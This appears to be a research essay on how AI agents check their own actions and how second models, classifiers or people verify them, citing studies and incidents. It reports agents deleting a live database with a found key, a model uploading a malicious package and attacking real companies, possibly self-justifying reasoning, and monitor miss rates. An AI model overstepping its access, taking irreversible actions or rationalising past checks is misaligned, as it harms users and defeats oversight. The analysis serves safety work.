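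*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured a related failure by planting identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen openly available models that do not reason at length before answering were, on average, 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own answer than from the same error in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer.

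The models could correct the same error when it came from a user, so lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap. Tsui traced the gap to training examples, which rarely show a model making an error and then correcting it. The training of models that reason at length includes many such corrections, and their gap was small or even reversed. The 64.5% figure therefore should not be applied to the reasoning models that now run most agents. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found is more relevant because it persisted in reasoning models.

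### What has changed since 2023

Self-correction used to make models less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

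When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. The models could sometimes produce a better answer on a second attempt but could not identify which of their answers was right.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length on problems whose answers a program can check. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems and examined how they reconsidered their answers when they kept reasoning after reaching a first one. Over 90% of these reconsiderations left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

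Those percentages make the models look worse than they are, because many first answers needed no change. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. The final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, although the models used 17% to 48% of their output to reconsider. If a model's first answers were right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would correct about 12% of its errors.

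So review no longer tends to make a model's answers worse, but in these experiments, review without new information helped only a little. Kang and colleagues tested 2025 models on mathematics and did not count errors that a model corrected before its first answer. Current agents are much more capable and can also run tests, which gives them some of the feedback that the 2023 models lacked.

### The same model in a fresh context

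A fresh context helps a model catch some errors it would otherwise miss, as the fall in the ratings from 99% to 89% suggests. The developer only has to start a new conversation that contains the proposed command and the facts needed to judge it, but not the reasoning that led to it.

The gain depends on whether the model has the knowledge to recognize the error. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When the same errors came from a user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that many. Some of the rest were probably beyond the models' knowledge, and the models may have overlooked others again.

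In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 harder software tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that each proposed fix worked. This reviewer had a fresh context and could read the files, but could not run tests. In one variation, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

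| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate | Working fix rated above a failed one | The same, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Guessing would rank the working fix above the failed one 50% of the time, so these reviewers did little better than chance. The models in Khullar's experiment reached 99% in a fresh context, but on easier tasks. A fresh context seems to work well when any unbiased reviewer could see the error, and poorly when finding it takes more understanding than the model has.

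Both reviewers were too confident about fixes, whether their own or another model's, so leniency towards their own work was not the main problem either. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than those of a different model, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own.

In the database case, a fresh context could help a lot. A copy of the model that sees only a delete command and a server with an order from four seconds ago has no earlier belief to bias its check. But if it sees nothing that distinguishes the two databases, it will have to guess, as the original agent did.

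### Prompts to pause or look for faults

Prompting a model to pause can lead it to correct errors it would otherwise leave. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the gap between how often the models corrected their own errors and how often they corrected the user's shrank by 89.3%. This is the best evidence that something like the first step of STAR can work for an AI model, because "Wait" gave the models no information about the error.

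However, every problem in that benchmark contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as GPT-4 did in 2023. An agent that doubts everything will stop for harmless commands too, and its users may start to ignore it.

Telling a reviewer to look for bugs has a similar limitation. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the new data out, and put the chance at 25%. The fix failed. Across all the models, telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failed fixes they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%.

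Part of that improvement came from general pessimism. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for fixes that worked and fixes that failed, so it became no better at telling them apart. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for the fixes that failed, but 100 tasks were too few to establish that the difference was real.

Confidence estimates made during a task are just as hard to use. Kaddour and colleagues also had reviewers estimate the chance of success while an agent was still working. Confidence fell over the course of the task in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell by nearly as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An agent told to pause when unsure would therefore interrupt successful runs as well as failing ones. As in a plant, it is probably better to tie the pause to something observable, such as an unexpected error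 message or a command that deletes data.

Plant supervisors cannot see what an operator was thinking, but developers can read an agent's log to see whether it queried the server for the latest order before deleting the database or only wrote that it had checked.

### Tests and readings of the real state

A test or a reading gives an agent evidence that doesn't depend on what it already believes. This is the best objection to the nuclear argument, and nuclear practice already allows for it by accepting some functional tests in place of a second person. An agent can similarly run a program's tests after changing its code, or query a server before deleting anything, and it can do so far more often than a plant can test its pumps.

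The evidence still has to distinguish the right target from the wrong one. Listing the tables doesn't confirm that the agent is connected to orders-test, because orders-live has the same tables. The time of the latest order can identify the database, unless the test copy is also receiving orders. An agent that already believes it is connected to a test server may not think to check this, or may choose a query that would give the expected result on either database.

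An agent can also build its own misunderstanding into a safeguard it writes. In an incident reported in 2026, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One of the copies contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed back to the originals, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent wrote a cleanup script that protected the linked folders, but apparently not the folders inside them. The script deleted 48,218 of the original files in 103 seconds.

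The account comes from the developer's since-deleted Reddit post, so its details are uncertain. The old copy reportedly contained 7,332 files, and the script removed about 55,550. If the agent had first listed the files the script would delete and compared the total with the number it expected, it would have had a clear reason to stop, even without understanding the links.

The most reliable arrangement is for someone other than the agent to choose the test in advance. For example, a developer could configure the server to refuse to delete any database that has received an order in the past day, so that the agent neither chooses nor interprets the evidence. That safeguard could reasonably replace a second check on whether the database is in use, but not on whether anyone wanted it deleted. Even a good query is still part of a self-check if the agent chooses it and interprets the result.

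### A live database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a test version of the software, when it had a problem with a credential. To fix this, it deleted storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage contained the live database. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

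The agent does not seem to have checked what the storage contained. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." This is weak evidence of what happened, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question. But neither Crane nor Railway described any check before the deletion.

Restating the goal could have helped, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Predicting the effect probably would not have helped, since an agent that treated the storage as part of staging would have predicted no harm to customers. Looking up which database was on the storage would have been the most useful step, whereas a review after the deletion could only have confirmed the loss.

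Crane said he had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. An instruction to be careful therefore did not ensure that the agent checked, much as a required signature does not ensure that a verifier visits the valve.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains why a single command did so much damage. The key gave access to everything in the account. Someone who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a different route that deleted it immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that route. This change probably protects data better than an improved self-check would, because anyone who notices a deletion within two days can reverse it, so deletion is no longer a critical step.

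### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Unlike the PocketOS agent, some of these models stopped to check whether they were about to cause harm.

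Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. While registering, it wrote that the site's bot protection looked like the real internet. It added that an upload to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It went ahead, and 15 outside systems installed the package. This was a good self-check in form, because the model considered the right question before a critical step, but it reached the wrong answer.

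Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the command results from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to say whether each result was real, while the original often did not raise the question. But the original described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so the context had clearly affected its judgement. A check in a fresh context would probably have shown that the model was on the real internet.

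Recognizing that the site was real might not have been enough to stop the model. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the site was real. The share of replays in which the model said the site was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful action about 45% of the time, the same as before. The model abandoned that route every time only when a line in the results stated outright that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

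Anthropic also found weak signs that the model's written confidence did not match its internal state. The model may therefore have been reasoning partly to justify continuing, rather than to find out the truth. That would be worse than a mistake, because having the model ask itself a better question would not fix it. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

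A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A self-check at the start of a long task therefore offers little protection by the time the agent reaches the critical step, much as an operator who turns away from valve A has to identify it again.

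A second model, which Anthropic was using internally for research, went further and tested whether the internet was real. It found that the security certificates were genuine, but it gave more weight to oddities such as replies that seemed too fast, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone judged that 66% did. An agent's existing belief can therefore affect how it interprets evidence, even when the evidence itself doesn't depend on that belief.

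The research model stopped its attack when it recognized the name of a real company, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. An agent told to pause when unsure may also need an equally clear way to end the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

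Claude Opus 4.7 made an error similar to the one with the two valves. It found and attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. The model knew the company was real, so checking whether it was real would not have helped. It assumed the company had agreed to take part, and questioned this in only 1.5% of replays.

Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization. When then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not cover one. The more specific question worked because the agent had to find a source for its permission in the instructions, and there was none. The equivalent in the database example is to have the agent quote the line in which the developer asked it to delete that particular database.

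## A second AI model or a person checking an AI agent

A developer who wants more than a self-check can have another AI model or a person review an agent's action before the agent takes it. At a nuclear plant, separating the verifier from the performer in time and distance helps the verifier judge independently. This separation matters less for software, because two copies of a model can run on the same machine without exchanging information. The verifier's independence depends instead on which sources of error the agent and the verifier share.

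Suppose again that a developer asked an agent to delete orders-test, but the agent is about to delete orders-live. The table lists six ways to separate a verifier from that agent, and a developer can combine them.

| Separation | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| New context | Leniency toward the model's own action, and false beliefs it picked up during the task | Gaps in the model's knowledge, and anything false in what the verifier receives |
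| No access to the agent's explanation | Persuasion, such as a claim that the server holds only test data | Gaps in knowledge, and an ambiguous request |
| Different model | Some gaps and habits peculiar to one model | Errors that many models make |
| Different developer | Some effects of shared training data and methods | Errors learned from text that every developer uses |
| Different evidence | A misleading or misread result that the agent relied on | A wrong request, or a fault in the new evidence |
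| A person | Errors that come from how developers train AI models | Inattention, trust in the agent, and any error in a request the person wrote |

### A new context

A verifier in a new context can help even if it is a copy of the agent's own model. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents often recognize a command that deletes every file as dangerous when asked about it, but miss the same danger during a task or even run the command. The researchers built a system that rewrites each proposed action as a general description, which is easier for models to judge, and then has a separate verifier criticize the action.

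A new context also removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, which was strongest when a model judged an action it had just generated and weak or absent when another model or a person had written it. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on a fixed set of examples will therefore tend to overestimate how well it monitors itself in use.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found much less benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors, either in the same session or in a new one. It had apparently written the originals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, was 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, not a significant difference. The planted errors were not the model's own, so it may have had less reason to be lenient.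 Song also had no raw output for these reviews, which makes the comparison less reliable than Khullar's.

### No access to the agent's explanation

The agent may tell its verifier that the server holds only test data. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured how a stated conclusion like this affects a verifier. Six AI agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw material to receiving goods at a shop, and each filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps and asked an auditor, running on a different model, which step the fault had entered at. An agent that raised an alarm could name the step it suspected.

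The table shows how often the auditor found the right step when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini. In about 60% of these cases, none of the agents had named it.

| What the auditor read | No agent named the right step | An agent named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reports including the suspected step | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the suspected step | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

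An auditor that read reports with wrong suspicions scored well below the 20% expected from picking one of the five steps at random. More capable auditors also deferred to the wrong suspicions. When Arslan removed the suspected step from these reports, accuracy rose by 9 to 23 points for GPT-5 and by 31 to 39 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

However, removing a correct suspicion made the auditor less accurate. On the figures in the table, withholding the suspicion improves average accuracy only if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time, because accuracy rises 41.2 points when they are wrong and falls 14.7 points when they are right. Most agents' actions are fine, so telling the verifier what the agent thinks would usually give higher average accuracy, but that is a poor measure of a safety check, which exists for the minority of actions that are wrong. The loss in accuracy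 also depends on what else the verifier can see. In a simulated software delivery chain, removing the suspicion raised accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% where the agents were wrong and made no significant difference where they were right.

The auditor seldom found anything the agents had missed. Under a neutral prompt, it blamed no one in the 7,996 fault-free cases where the agents had raised no alarm. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34% of the time with one set of agents and 63% with another.

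Other experiments had similar results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower scores when they also saw details of an earlier evaluation, including its score, though the effect was weakest for code review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), every model found fewer security flaws when the prompt framed the code reassuringly, and an explicit verdict that the code was safe generally had more effect than a softer hint. A developer who passes the agent's verdict to the verifier therefore makes the check less independent.

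### Another model or another developer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. It used published multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

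Agreement matters because a verifier that reaches the same wrong answer as the agent will approve it, but will object if it reaches a different one, even if that is also wrong. Comparing the models' agreement with random choice exaggerates how alike they are, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and even people answering independently would agree on them more often than chance. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong. Since a verifier may know the right answer when the agent does not, the figures do not show how likely it is to miss an agent's error.

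*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) comes closer to that number. The researchers looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another developer, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This doesn't contradict the 60% figure, because the 9.6% is a share of all the first model's consistent errors, including those the second model avoided.

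Using a checking model from a different developer seems to help only a little by itself. With other measured features held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 points on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. The models they studied date from 2025 or earlier, so the errors of current models may overlap more or less than this.

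Experiments on verification favor using a different model as the checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine sets and check answers to them. The sets covered mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. They measured a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

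Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a verifier in the same model family, and most from one in another family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. This happened even though the verifiers saw only the problem and the answer, so a new context alone was not enough to prevent it. Part of the reason self-checking helped least may be that recent models already check their work as they answer, which leaves less for a second pass by the same model to find. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

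A checker's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in difficult mathematics by two stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models identified Claude's errors more easily. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude checking its own session. A weak model from another developer resembles an unqualified verifier at a plant, who may be independent of the operator but doesn't know what a correct alignment looks like.

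Song also compared pairs of reviews. Two new-context reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Of the errors found by at least one reviewer in a pair, both reviewers found 41% when the pair was Claude and GPT-5.4, and 52% when it was two sessions of Claude. A second review by the same model therefore adds something, but less than a review by a different model.

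### Different evidence

Two capable models from different developers will still make the same error if both rely on a false note that orders-live is a test copy. *EAIR* (2026), a catalog of risks in business systems that use several AI agents, includes the case where a system counts several apparent confirmations as independent even though they come from one source. A verifier that reads the latest order from the server avoids the problem, as long as it identifies the server from the request rather than from the agent's note.

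In Arslan's experiment, when the agents were wrong, giving the auditor the original documents helped more than removing the agents' conclusion from their reports. Even with the documents, the auditor left four cases in ten unsolved, so a verifier can still misinterpret separate evidence.

Agents can also leave out warnings when they pass on evidence. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes agents that pass on a claim of permission without saying that nobody has verified it. The next model then treats the permission as settled and approves risky actions much more often. The researchers recommend storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, because a written reminder helped some models but made others refuse too much.

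### A reviewer in use

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most individual and team plans to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

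The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions. When engineers put both back, the classifier became worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. Of the six separations, the classifier has a new context, no access to the agent's explanations and often a different model. However, it has the same developer as the agent and originally had almost no evidence of its own.

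Without that evidence, if the agent sends a delete command containing only an identifier it looked up, the classifier cannot determine whether the identifier belongs to orders-test or orders-live. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for computing jobs that the user never named. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company has since given the classifier a few more facts, such as the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

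The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length about only the actions it flagged. The table shows the error rates Anthropic published for the two stages combined.

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data | 5.7% missed |

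The test covered only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The test also leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user would fix this kind of error, but using a different model may not, because the request itself is vague.

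The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment with deliberately varied and often vague requests for jobs such as deleting old branches. Auto mode missed 81% of the 142 actions the researchers judged unsafe and blocked 20% of the 111 they judged safe. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of the unsafe ones that did. The exact rates are uncertain because the site is a secondary source and another Claude model did much of the judging. Even so, the result suggests that a 17% miss rate is too low an estimate for vague requests.

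OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer acts only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, the set of files and network connections it may normally use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in OpenAI's own use and missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped. The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4, considers the user's intent, the context and the action's likely effect. It does not review actions inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

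Both companies have to balance misses against false alarms. The second stage of Anthropic's process cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses among the 52 real actions from 6.6% to 17%. OpenAI similarly accepted somewhat more misses in a separate agent that reviews code, so that developers would trust its warnings. For a critical step, such as deleting a database, stopping after the first stage may be better, because an unnecessary question does far less harm than losing data.

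### People who approve an agent's actions

A person doesn't share a model's training and may know things that aren't in any file, such as which database the shop uses. But the user who approves a command often wrote the request, which makes them more like the plant's planner than an independent verifier. If they typed orders-live by mistake, checking the command against the request won't reveal the error.

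Anthropic tested how carefully people review commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The published counts show how far the two checks overlap:

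| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose the classifier is the first check and a person then reviews everything it allows. The classifier alone lets 116 dangerous commands through. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, people would catch 13.6% of those, or about 16, leaving 100. They caught only 6, leaving 110, so the overlap in misses removed about 60% of an already small benefit. In Yang and Park's formula, this is a weight of about 0.62, somewhat above THERP's high level of dependence, but the estimate is based on only six caught commands.

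The testers alone let 910 commands through. Adding the classifier reduced that to 110, close to the 100 expected if their misses were unrelated. The same overlap of about 10 commands removes most of the benefit of a weak second check but hardly affects a strong one. People and models can miss the same dangerous commands without sharing any training, because some of these commands look harmless to almost anyone.

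The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles how human inspectors miss more faults when faults are rare. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomly chose when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see it late.

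The test probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment and had no real project to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the alternative to manual approval. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is too low for a developer to count a routine approval click as a reliable second check.

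In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem, because OpenAI's reviewer approved an even larger share of the requests it saw and still caught nine in ten planted cases of overstepping. A verifier may rarely object because it sees few bad actions. Only tests with known errors can distinguish this from carelessness, and the same is true of verifiers at a nuclear plant.

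Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more preferences about plans than about commands. People might pay more attention if a classifier handled routine commands and sent them only the doubtful ones, but they might also assume that the classifier had caught anything serious. Neither company reports a test of this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

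### Less care when another will check

AI models do not tire, but an agent could still work less carefully when its context indicates that a verifier will catch its errors. The closest test is in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026). Shehata and Li had three models find an identifier by following three linked facts through a log, and they included a wrong identifier as a suggestion in every prompt. They tested each model with three kinds of background text, giving nine combinations of model and text. In some runs, they told the model that one or more named AI auditors would correct its errors.

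Mentioning one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. The other large drops came when the prompt said that two or more auditors had already agreed on the wrong identifier. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to between 9% and 43%, depending on the text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Most of the harm therefore came from models deferring to a stated answer, not from expecting a check. The auditors existed only in the prompt, and the models took no actions with lasting effects.

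Arslan also tested the idea in the supply chain. Some agents read that each was personally responsible for raising problems, and others read that the responsibility was shared. Arslan had predicted that shared responsibility would reduce warnings more in chains with more companies, but found no such effect in either model tested.

Nobody seems to have tested the closest parallel to the plant situation, in which an agent is about to run an irreversible command and knows that a separate verifier will review it. A simple experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without the knowledge that a verifier will review their commands, and count how often they look up the target before acting.

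Agents that divide a job among themselves check less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had to catch nearly all cases while keeping costs down, and could not fully achieve both. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight coders caught a smaller share of cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

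Team members tended to finish their own part without testing the whole program, and were less likely than a single agent to fix the harms they found. Differences in testing, finding and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This looks like social loafing, but the agents were told to do separate parts, so they may have been following their assignments. The explanation also fitted less well in a second task, building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points.

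Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Giving one coder responsibility for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, worked better. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points on average across the models, and by 32 when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. *EAIR* describes the corresponding failure in business systems, where each agent's record lists another agent as responsible for a required check, and the case closes with a signature although nobody has done the check.
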